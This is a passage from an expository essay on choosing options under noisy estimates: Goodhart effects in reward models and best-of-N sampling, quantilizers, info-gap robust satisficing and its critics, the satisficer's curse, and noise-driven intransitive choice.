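- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

As t grows, the average true value of the options with a proxy of at least t then approaches the average for all options. Kwa and colleagues point out that a satisficer could also choose at random among options above a threshold, so a very high aspiration level would not protect against such errors.

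They also prove that the average true value of the selected options can grow without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens if V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet the condition on the ratio, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio stays at 1/e.

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see which case applies in practice. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the other's scores on random strings of text. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but warn that future reward models may differ and that errors are probably not independent of true value.

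El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the correlation between goal and proxy among the options with the highest proxy values. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises with the proxy only up to a fixed level. By their formula, that level is 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and 0.58 if it averages 1, compared with 0.50 for a random choice.

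They find strong Goodhart effects when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. For such cases, they suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the share of options picked, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.99 justifies picking no smaller a share than the top 14%, and picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, one can be far more selective.

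### When worse answers have larger errors

If the error is independent of true value, best-of-N never does worse on average than a random choice, however heavy the error's tail, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to get the top score. Best-of-N can do worse than random only if the error depends on the answer's quality, and then it can do so even with normal distributions.

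Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and spread σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and spread σw. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) spreads. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up at about

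n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

Beyond that point accuracy falls, eventually to zero. For example, suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.4, the crossing comes at about 23 answers. With a spread of 1.3 it comes at about 260, and with 1.2 at about 270,000, so a small difference in spread can determine whether the fall is observed at all.

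Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread. Light tails are therefore only partly reassuring, since a reward model whose scores look normally distributed can still fail if they vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among options with a proxy above a high threshold m is about

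m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, the fraction is the shrinkage weight α from the optimizer's curse. It is negative only if c is below −a. Since a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy across all options, such a proxy would already mislead on ordinary cases, where someone could notice. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a negative fraction. The goal then keeps rising with the proxy, although the correlation among the top options goes to zero. They call this outcome benign.

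In their heavy-tailed example, extreme proxy values come with no such warning. The goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and options with lower goal values are more likely to have huge errors. In one version, options with a proxy above 20 have an average goal of only about 0.0025, because selection has picked out the nearly worthless options, which are the most likely to have huge errors. Unexpectedly, the average goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the result in this example depends on how error varies with value as well as on how heavy the tail is.

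### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

One remedy is to keep the maximization but correct the scores. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to maths problems. The network reproduces them badly for unusual answers, so they subtract a penalty proportional to its error from each answer's score and pick the answer with the highest corrected score. This is pessimistic scoring, which lowers an option's score when its estimate is uncertain. With this correction, accuracy on the grade-school problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

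This program still picks the answer with the highest score, so it is a better-specified maximizer. Its penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is rather than how large the answer's error is likely to be, which means the program isn't quite the calibrated maximizer of the earlier sections.

On the difficult reasoning tasks, a cruder rule did best. It picked the most familiar answer and ignored the reward model's score. At N = 512 it was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the corrected score and 1.7% for the raw one. This is close to a heuristic beating a maximizer, although the rule needs a trained network and still maximizes familiarity. Part of its success may come from how answers were formatted. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from near the top of 1,000 to 996th place, but that answer had also failed to give its result in the required form.

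### Selecting less sharply

Another approach leaves the scores alone and spreads the choice over several good-looking answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what such a rule has to balance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

C/N + ε√N

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, and C measures how rarely the language model produces the answers the comparison policy would give. The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as in a single draw, so if the reward model's errors are concentrated in a few rare answers, its mean squared error can grow N-fold. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N =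 100. At N = 10,000 the second term reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

The alternatives choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Soft best-of-N makes the probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so a larger β favors high scores more strongly. Huang and colleagues make them proportional to how far each score lies above a cutoff. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor coined the term "quantilizer" for a rule that chooses at random from a top fraction of what a trusted process would produce. This table applies the rules to four answers, with β = 1, a cutoff of 1 and a quantilizer that uses the top half.

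| Score | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Score above cutoff | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 17% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

If a bug raised the top score from 4 to 40, soft best-of-N and the cutoff rule, which recalculates its cutoff from the scores, would both pick that answer almost every time. The quantilizer would still pick it half the time, because it uses only the order of the scores.

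Softening can make the choice worse when the reward model is perfectly accurate, because best-of-N then always returns the best of the N answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that favour best-of-N in this case and can favour the soft version when the reward model has errors. In the paper's experiment with a weak reward model, softening helped limit the decline at large N.

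Khattar and colleagues found modest gains from softening at N = 75. The best setting of β raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. When the error was in the objects' positions, the gain was about one percentage point. Each figure comes from 600 runs, and the researchers tried four settings, so chance may explain part of the gains.

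Soft best-of-N and the cutoff rule are also forms of maximization, with a better-specified objective. Each approximates the policy that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the language model's usual answers, though they measure the departure differently. Soft best-of-N corresponds to a penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Developers also use this penalty when they train models on reward-model scores.

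Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Under the power law from the earlier table, one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that produces such an answer once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 20. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015, compared with up to 1.4 for best-of-10. The penalty therefore barely increases, and the answers are almost exactly as good as before.

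Huang and colleagues prove that their cutoff rule has the best possible guarantee in their setting, and that this guarantee does not get worse as N grows. But Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that the cutoff rule stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable. Their method adjusts the selection rule for each question. It selects cautiously when many answers score close to the maximum, and aggressively when few do. In tests with up to 1,024 answers, it reached higher quality than the cutoff rule, and quality did not decline as it did with best-of-N. The adjustment can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, because it estimates the shape of the tail from the top few scores.

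### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyse a rule that chooses at random from the top 1/M of a language model's answers. This rule is a quantilizer with the language model as the trusted process. With M = 10, a program can draw 1,000 answers, rank them and pick one of the top 100 at random. Drawing 10,000 answers and picking from the top 1,000 makes the ranking more precise, but the program still picks from the top tenth.

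A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of answers makes no answer more than M times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most M times what it would be without selection. Suppose one in 10,000 plans from a trusted process would cause £1 million of damage, an expected harm of £100 per plan. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, so the expected harm is at most £1,000. If the harmful plans get the highest scores, choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans selects a harmful one 63% of the time, and the expected harm is about £630,000.

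The bound holds for any kind of error, including errors that depend on the plan's quality, but it requires weaker selection. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the chosen plans are good. If the trusted process is itself dangerous, ten times its harm may be unacceptable, and even a risk of one in 1,000 adds up over thousands of decisions.

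A quantilizer is a heuristic procedure because it is designed to ignore how much scores differ within the top group. Like the 37% rule for hiring, it can also be derived from maximization. Sriraman and Block do this by maximizing the expected score minus a penalty that applies only when an answer becomes more than M times as likely as before.

They also defend ordinary best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if success means winning a comparison with a typical answer. Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal for expected reward. The results are compatible because the win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. A user who cares how much damage a bad answer does has more reason to select cautiously.

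### Choosing how hard to maximize

Each of these rules has a setting whose best value depends on how the proxy errs. Yano and colleagues try to estimate that value from the scores alone. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores of the answers so far, treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops sampling once the number of answers passes the estimated n*. This improved accuracy on problems where best-of-N would have become less accurate with more answers, but not on those where more answers kept helping. The method fails if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones.

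Khattar and colleagues instead used error-free scores to recalibrate how much weight the verifier gave to safety and progress. In one group of tasks that involved avoiding people, 86% of runs were completed safely at N = 75 with the recalibrated verifier and soft selection, compared with 70% with ordinary best-of-N. But across all the held-out tasks, recalibration barely changed the average when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and made it worse when the arm responded too weakly.

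## Is it better to secure a good enough result than to seek the best one?

A quantilizer avoids relying on the highest scores because some of them are likely to be errors. A decision maker can also guard against error through robust satisficing, which means deciding what result she needs and choosing the option that would still deliver it if her estimates were badly wrong. Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that looks good enough, but a robust satisficer compares all the options by how much error each could tolerate.

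The Israeli engineer Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which makes this comparison without probabilities. Suppose a farmer has to choose between a new wheat variety, A, and a familiar one, B. Her best estimates are 10 tonnes per hectare for A and 8 for B, but she is much less sure about A, so she gives A an error scale of 4 and B an error scale of 1. For any number h ≥ 0, she considers all yields within 4h of 10 for A and within h of 8 for B. At h = 0 each range contains only the estimate, and both ranges widen as h grows. She doesn't have to say how large h might be or how likely any yield is.

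She then sets a requirement, such as the 7 tonnes she needs to repay a loan. An option's robustness is the largest h at which even the worst yield in its range meets the requirement. The worst yield for A is 10 − 4h, which falls to 7 at h = 0.75. The worst yield for B is 8 − h, which falls to 7 at h = 1, so B is more robust. In general,

robustness = (estimate − requirement) / error scale

and it is zero if the estimate is below the requirement. The last two columns of this table show each variety's chance of meeting the requirement if true yields follow bell curves centred on the estimates, with the error scales as standard deviations.

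| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 60% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 89% | 99.9% |

A is more robust if the farmer needs more than about 7.33 tonnes, and B is more robust if she needs less. A plug-in maximizer would plant A in either case. Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, because the new option looks better but is much more uncertain. She should keep the familiar option if it is good enough and risk the new one otherwise.

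Ben-Haim also argues that satisficing is more robust than optimizing, because an option has zero robustness for achieving its own estimate. That is true of every option, including B if the farmer requires 8 tonnes. But a fair comparison has to hold the maximizer and the satisficer to the same requirement. If the farmer plants A because it has the highest estimate, and requires only 7 tonnes, her choice still has a robustness of 0.75.

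### When is the more robust option more likely to succeed?

In the table, the more robust variety always has the better chance of success. Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* proves a theorem about when this happens, known as the proxy theorem. He calls robustness a proxy for the probability of success.

Someone can sometimes pick the option more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities. If the farmer knew that B would yield exactly 8 tonnes, B would be certain to meet any requirement up to 8 tonnes and certain to miss any higher one. She could plant B if she needed 8 tonnes or less and A if she needed more, and her choice would be at least as likely to succeed as the other variety, however A's yields were distributed.

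The general theorem has two main conditions. First, each option's performance must depend on a single uncertain number, and must either never fall or never rise as that number increases. Ben-Haim notes that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because an investor can often combine many uncertain returns into one total. Second, the ranges must be "coherent" with the true probabilities, which roughly means that they change between options in step with the true distributions. (This is unrelated to coherence of preferences.) Given the first condition and some technical ones, robustness and probability of success rank two options in the same order if and only if the second condition holds.

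Coherence holds if neither the ranges nor the probabilities depend on which option the farmer chooses. It also holds if the options' distributions have the same shape after rescaling and her ranges have the right centres and relative widths. In that second case, she would have to know that A's errors are four times as large as B's, but not how large either is or whether they follow a bell curve.

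Robustness can be misleading when performance doesn't consistently rise or fall with the uncertain quantity. Suppose a farmer expects 500 mm of rain. One crop succeeds with anything between 400 and 600 mm, and another with anything above 420 mm. The first crop is more robust, because the forecast can be wrong by 100 mm before the crop fails, compared with 80 mm for the second. But if rainfall follows a bell curve centered on the forecast with a standard deviation of 100 mm, the first crop succeeds 68% of the time and the second 79%. Robustness measures only the distance from the forecast to the nearest failure, so it doesn't count the second crop's success in very wet years.

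Wrong error scales can also reverse the ranking. If B's error scale were really 4 and A's were 1, the farmer who needs 7 tonnes would still plant B and have a 60% chance of success. Planting A would have given her a 99.9% chance.

Another problem is that the chances in the table assume that true yields are centred on the estimates. The optimizer's curse shows that this holds for properly corrected estimates but usually not for raw ones. Suppose wheat varieties in her region average 5 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2, and her error scales are also standard deviations. Shrinkage then lowers A's estimate from 10 to 6 and B's from 8 to 7.4. If she needs 7.5 tonnes, A is more robust on the raw estimates (0.63 against 0.50), but after shrinkage B has a 46% chance of success and A only 20%.

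In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim offers robust satisficing as a possible answer to the optimizer's curse that doesn't require a prior. But to tell whether her ranges have the right centres, the farmer needs some of the knowledge a prior would require. Ben-Haim suggests that animals and firms can arrive at coherent ranges by trial and error, because those that do survive more often. This might explain the habits of foraging animals, but it doesn't much help a farmer planting a variety for the first time.

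### What counts as success?

Even when the theorem applies, the decision maker may care about something other than the probability of success. That probability depends only on whether the harvest meets the requirement, not on the size of any shortfall or surplus. This suits Ben-Haim's foraging animal, which dies if it loses more than a critical amount of energy. It suits the farmer less well if she can sell her surplus. If her estimates are well calibrated and she needs 7 tonnes, planting B raises her chance of success from 77% to 84% but lowers her average harvest by 2 tonnes.

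Ben-Haim also applies the theory to an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 49 white and 51 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the $1,000 prize is for black or for white. No estimate of the second urn's contents makes the first urn strictly better for both bets. Ben-Haim attributes the preference to people wanting an acceptable chance of winning, and the first urn guarantees them at least 49% on either bet.

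Robust satisficing makes these choices understandable, but it doesn't make people win more often. If unknown urns contain 50% white balls on average, someone betting on white would win slightly more often by choosing those urns. The robust satisficer is instead more likely to get a bet with an acceptable chance of winning.

### The case for a new standard of rationality

Simon recommended satisficing because human minds are limited. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that under radical uncertainty, where nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the outcomes, robust satisficing is the right standard even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. More thinking would not supply the missing information.

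Their main example is a 17-year-old choosing a college. The usual advice is to pick the college with the highest total weighted score. But the scores are guesses, she may lose interest in field biology, and she can't predict whether she will like her roommate or whether the best professor will leave. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that she ask which college would still be satisfactory if many of her guesses were wrong. A college with three field biologists, unlike a college with only one, would still suit her if one left. Similarly, someone saving for retirement might ask which investments would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

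The argument is most convincing when several options look about equally good. If a student has narrowed her list to excellent colleges, small differences in their total scores are probably noise, but the colleges may differ a lot in how well they would suit her if something went wrong. Considering robustness adds this information, which the totals left out. A maximizer could also use it, though, by including the possible changes in her scores.

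Schwartz and colleagues say that comparing the numbers of biologists requires no judgement of probability. But if all three biologists at the first college were about to retire, and the only one at the second had just arrived, the student would have to take that into account. Counting departures measures robustness fairly only if departures are about equally likely at both colleges, or if she adjusts for the difference. She can do this without exact probabilities, but she needs some idea of what is likely.

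Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a robust satisficer is "still trying to maximize something", namely her confidence in a good enough outcome. She is still an explicit maximizer, but she scores each option by its robustness rather than its estimated value. She also needs an estimate and an error scale for every option, which is more information than most heuristics require.

### Does the method depend too much on the estimate?

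Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and longtime critic of info-gap theory, proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, Abraham Wald's 1940s rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. We can picture the proof as a game in which the farmer names a variety and a value of h, and an opponent then picks the worst yield in the resulting range. She scores h if the yield meets her requirement and nothing if it doesn't. When she needs 7 tonnes, her best move is to name B and h = 1, which is also what info-gap theory recommends.

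Ben-Haim agrees that an analyst can describe either method in terms of the other, but says that they require different knowledge. In ordinary maximin, the farmer first decides how large the errors could be. If she settles on h = 1, the worst yields are 6 for A and 7 for B, so she plants B however much she needs. A robust satisficer who needs 7.5 tonnes plants A. Both Ben-Haim and Sniedovich can be right, because in Sniedovich's theorem the farmer can choose h as part of her decision, while Ben-Haim is comparing his method with a version of maximin in which h is fixed. The theorem undermines the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but it doesn't show that the method leads to bad decisions.

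Sniedovich's other, more serious objection, made in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), is that info-gap theory tests decisions only near an estimate, although its supporters recommend it for cases where the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. For example, suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 50. One policy works only if the quantity is between 40 and 60. Another works everywhere except between 55 and 56. The first has a robustness of 10 and the second only 5, so info-gap theory recommends the first, even though it fails across 80% of the range. That is sensible if the estimate is rarely wrong by more than 10, but not if it is little better than a guess.

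In an online review in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich applies this to the paper by Schwartz and colleagues. They describe robust satisficing as choosing the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest range of conditions, but info-gap theory doesn't measure that range. The same decision can have high, low or zero robustness depending on where the estimate lies.

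Ben-Haim replies that analysts use maximin to find how bad the worst case is, and info-gap theory to find how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He denies that the theory is local, because if the model can be very wrong before that happens, the analyst can be confident far from the estimate. This is a fair reply when an option's robustness is large compared with any plausible error. But the analyst has to judge whether it is, and the theory is meant for people who don't know how large the errors could be. The reply also doesn't help an analyst rank options that all have low robustness.

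The estimate matters much less when a single uncertain number affects all the options in the same direction. If one sea wall holds against a rise of up to 1.5 metres and another against a rise of up to 2 metres, the second is more robust for any estimate below 1.5 metres, and it also works over a wider range. Sniedovich's objection is much stronger when decisions can fail in several different ways, as most long-term policies can.

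He also asks how people should decide what is good enough. Raising the requirement can lower robustness and never raises it, so a sensible person would want to see how much robustness she would lose before setting it. Sometimes the requirement is fixed from outside, as when a regulator limits how often a machine may fail. But the farmer may be unsure whether she needs 7 tonnes or 7.5, and the recommendation changes within that range. Sniedovich dates his main objections to 2006, and the dispute was still going on in 2022.

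### Is robust satisficing a principle or a rule of thumb?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) sets aside info-gap theory and examines Robust Decision Making, a related method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts use computers to simulate many possible futures, then look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared carbon taxes, clean-technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions representing plausible futures.

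Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a rule of thumb needs a record of success. Robust satisficing is too new to have one, since the policies it is meant for take decades to show results. They therefore examine it as a principle of rational choice, which has to be justified by argument alone.

Their first concern is that the principle may bring probabilities back in. To say that one policy is satisfactory in "more" futures than another, an analyst has to decide how much each future counts. If she counts them all equally, she is in effect treating them as equally likely. Choosing the policy that is satisfactory in the most futures is then the same as maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for any other.

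She could instead count probability distributions, and prefer the policy whose expected result is satisfactory under more of them. But if the weights on the distributions are themselves probabilities, they combine into a single distribution. For example, if she gives equal weight to a 20% and a 60% chance of severe warming, she is committed to a 40% chance. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that no single distribution need be correct, so the weights aren't probabilities, but they aren't sure it succeeds. The reply clearly doesn't help if she counts futures, since exactly one of them will happen.

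Info-gap theory measures distance from an estimate instead of counting futures, which is why Sniedovich calls it local. Supporters of robust satisficing must therefore either weight the possible futures, which looks like assigning probabilities, or rely on an estimate that may be poor.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust choice should aim for good enough results rather than for the policy that is best under the largest number of distributions. They defend satisficing by comparing the distributions to voters. Suppose combining a tax with a subsidy is best under 60% of them and a tax alone is best under 40%. If the analyst divides the combined policy into two versions, each best under 30%, the tax wins. If each distribution instead counts as a vote for every policy that is satisfactory under it, dividing a policy in two needn't change the result.

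This works only if "satisfactory" means reaching a fixed level. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually define it as coming close to the best available policy, so adding a new policy can still change which of the existing policies ranks first. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed level, especially for catastrophes, because a disaster is just as bad if nobody could have avoided it. But they note that some voting methods need no threshold, which they regard as the strongest obstacle to justifying the emphasis on satisficing.

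A satisficing rule can also allow a choice that is worse in every respect. If two wheat varieties were certain to yield 8 and 20 tonnes, both would be perfectly robust for a farmer who needs 7. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing be only one condition of a rational choice, so the farmer can use other reasons to choose among the options that meet it. In this example, she would go back to maximizing and choose the 20-tonne variety.

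### Thresholds select errors too

A satisficer, who accepts any option that looks good enough, is still subject to the optimizer's curse. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Overestimated options are more likely to pass the threshold, and self-improvement loops accept harmful changes for the same reason.

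Suppose projects' true values average 0, with a spread of 1, and errors in the estimates have the same spread. If a manager accepts projects whose estimates exceed 1, about 24% pass. Their estimates average 1.83 but their true values average only 0.92, so the typical accepted project falls short of the 1 that counts as good enough. To accept only projects with an expected true value of at least 1, she would have to require an estimate of at least 2.

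She might try to learn this from experience, but *Naive Calibration* (2022) shows how that can go wrong. It studies an entrepreneur who has records only of the projects she accepted. They did worse than she had estimated, so she concludes that her estimates are biased and becomes stricter. The stricter threshold makes the apparent bias larger, so she becomes stricter still. In the example above, a manager who repeatedly subtracted the average shortfall from her estimates would end up requiring an estimate of about 2.56 instead of 2, and would accept fewer than half of the projects worth accepting.

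A threshold can work well despite overvaluation. If projects arrive one at a time and the manager takes the first with an estimate above 1, she looks at about four on average and gets an average true value of 0.92. If she instead looked at five every time and took the one with the highest estimate, she would average 0.82. The threshold does better because it lets her stop early when she finds a promising project and keep looking when she doesn't. But if she already has many projects to choose from, picking the highest estimate does better. With a hundred projects, it gives an average true value of 1.77.

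Robust satisficing has the same problem as the simple threshold, because its scores also contain errors. Suppose ten wheat varieties all fall short of what the farmer needs by half their error scale. The one that looks most robust will still have an apparent robustness of about 1 on average, although every variety would fail. To avoid this false margin of safety, she would have to correct the estimates before calculating robustness.

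## Can noise make inconsistent choices the most rewarding ones?

Late noise is noise that enters while a decision maker is combining her estimates. It can lead her to choose badly even when the estimates are well calibrated, and it can make a rule that produces inconsistent choices more rewarding than a consistent one.

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose someone instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. If she owns C, she pays £1 to swap it for B, another £1 to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now owns what she started with and is £3 poorer, and the swaps can be repeated. The argument assumes that she pays for each swap without thinking about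 the next one, and philosophers disagree about how much it proves.

### Giving less weight to the loser

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, explain circular choices with a model called selective integration. The chooser compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each:

1. She reads both options' values on the current attribute, perhaps with some error (early noise).
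2. She gives the higher value a weight of 1 and the lower value a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.
3. She adds the weighted values to the two totals, and late noise shifts each total at random.

After the last attribute, she takes the option with the higher total. If w is 0, she weights everything equally. If w is 1, she ignores the lower value at every step.

The paper illustrates the result with three holidays whose scores are the same three numbers in a different order:

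| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Price | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Each holiday's scores add up to 45. Suppose the lower score on each attribute counts half (w = 0.5) when she compares two holidays. Against B, A wins on weather and price, so its total is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40. B wins only on culture, so its total is 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. In each pair, the winner is 5 points ahead on two attributes and 10 points behind on the third, and halving the lower scores makes the two small leads outweigh the larger deficit. Late noise makes her choices less predictable, but she still chooses A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time.

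### Why the bias can improve accuracy

Tsetsos and colleagues simulated the model choosing over 12 steps between an option whose values averaged 100 and one whose values averaged 95, both with a spread of 10. Without late noise, equal weighting (w = 0) was the most accurate, as standard theory predicts. With late noise, accuracy peaked at a w above zero, and the best w increased with the noise.

With equal weighting, the better option leads by 60 points on average after 12 steps. Halving the lower value increases the average lead to about 207 points, because the better option wins 64% of the steps and each win is worth nearly 50 extra points. Halving also amplifies the chance variation in the values, so without late noise it reduces accuracy from about 89% to 86%. But if late noise with a spread of 15 is added to each total at every step, halving is right 84% of the time, compared with only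 about 75% for equal weighting, because the noise is less likely to overturn the larger lead.

More early noise instead moves the best w back toward zero. When the values themselves are unreliable, winning a step is weaker evidence that an option is better, so there is less reason to reward the winner.

### Do people choose this way?

Tsetsos and colleagues tested the model in four experiments with 93 participants, who watched two streams of bars side by side and chose the stream with the higher average. In the first experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars per trial. On some trials the two averages were equal, but one stream had the higher bar in six of the nine pairs. Participants chose that stream 61–63% of the time.

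Participants did more than count wins, which would be a form of tallying. They were more likely to choose a stream when every bar in it was made slightly taller, even if it still lost most of the pairs. They were also much more accurate when the better stream was the more variable one, as selective integration predicts. For example, a stream of 20 and 10 has the same average as one of 15 and 15, but if w is 1, selective integration gives them totals of 20 and 15, while counting wins gives a tie.

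The bias towards frequent winners persisted in the second experiment, which slowed the bars to one pair per second. In the third, the bias was stronger with streams of 12 pairs than with streams of 6. Lack of time or information therefore doesn't seem to explain it.

The fourth experiment tested for circular choices directly. Its 21 participants repeatedly compared the same three job candidates, two at a time, on intelligence, motivation and experience. The researchers checked for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Eleven participants violated this requirement significantly, although one of them cycled in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

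A violation doesn't prove that someone's preferences were circular at any one moment. Suppose a person's ranking is A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. No mix of consistent rankings can make those three percentages total more than 200%. Only three participants significantly exceeded that limit. One chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% and C over A 82%. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the only obvious reason for rankings to shift in their task was a tendency to give more weight to the last attribute shown, and their simulations suggest that this effect was far too small to explain the violations. Shifting rankings are therefore an unlikely explanation for the other violations, but they can't be ruled out.

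In all four experiments, people with more estimated late noise also weighted more selectively, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Fitting the model to simulated choices produced no such correlation, so the correlation in the experiments is probably not an artefact of the method. Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, found a similar relationship when they reanalysed 144 people's choices between options that differed in the size and probability of a reward.

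We would expect this if people adapt their weighting to their own noise, but the correlations don't show that noise causes selective weighting. There is also some reason to doubt that people know how noisy they are. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* compared noise in reading a display with noise in combining its parts, after matching them so that each reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It attributes poor inference to blindness to noise. People might still learn a good weighting from feedback without knowing why it works.

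### When an added option reverses a choice

Noise can also justify a different kind of inconsistency. A 40% chance of $25 and a 30% chance of $33 have almost the same expected value. Adding a plainly worse version of one gamble tends to make people choose the original. For example, adding a 40% chance of $22 leads people to choose the first gamble, while adding a 25% chance of $33 leads them to choose the second. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the added option a decoy. The effect violates the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third option that nobody would choose.

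Howes and colleagues explained in 2016 how such reversals could maximize expected value. According to *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024), the agent in the 2016 model has a noisy calculation of each option's expected value and noisy comparisons of which option ranks higher on each attribute. She chooses the option with the highest expected value given both.

A simplified example shows how a decoy can change her choice. Suppose true values average 0 with a spread of 1, and the errors in her calculations have the same spread. She calculates 0 for A and 0.6 for B. Shrinkage halves B's estimate to 0.3, which is still above A's, so she chooses B. Then a decoy, D, is added. She calculates 0 for D too, but she can see that A is better than D on one attribute and equal on the other. Knowing that A is better than D raises A's expected value to 0.40, above B's 0.3, so she switches to A.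 She can't rank B against A in the same way, because B is better on one attribute and worse on the other.

If she could calculate values exactly, she would learn nothing new from the comparison with D, and her choice would never reverse. The inference also depends on where D came from. If a shop stocks D only because it is worse than A, A beating D is no evidence that A is good value.

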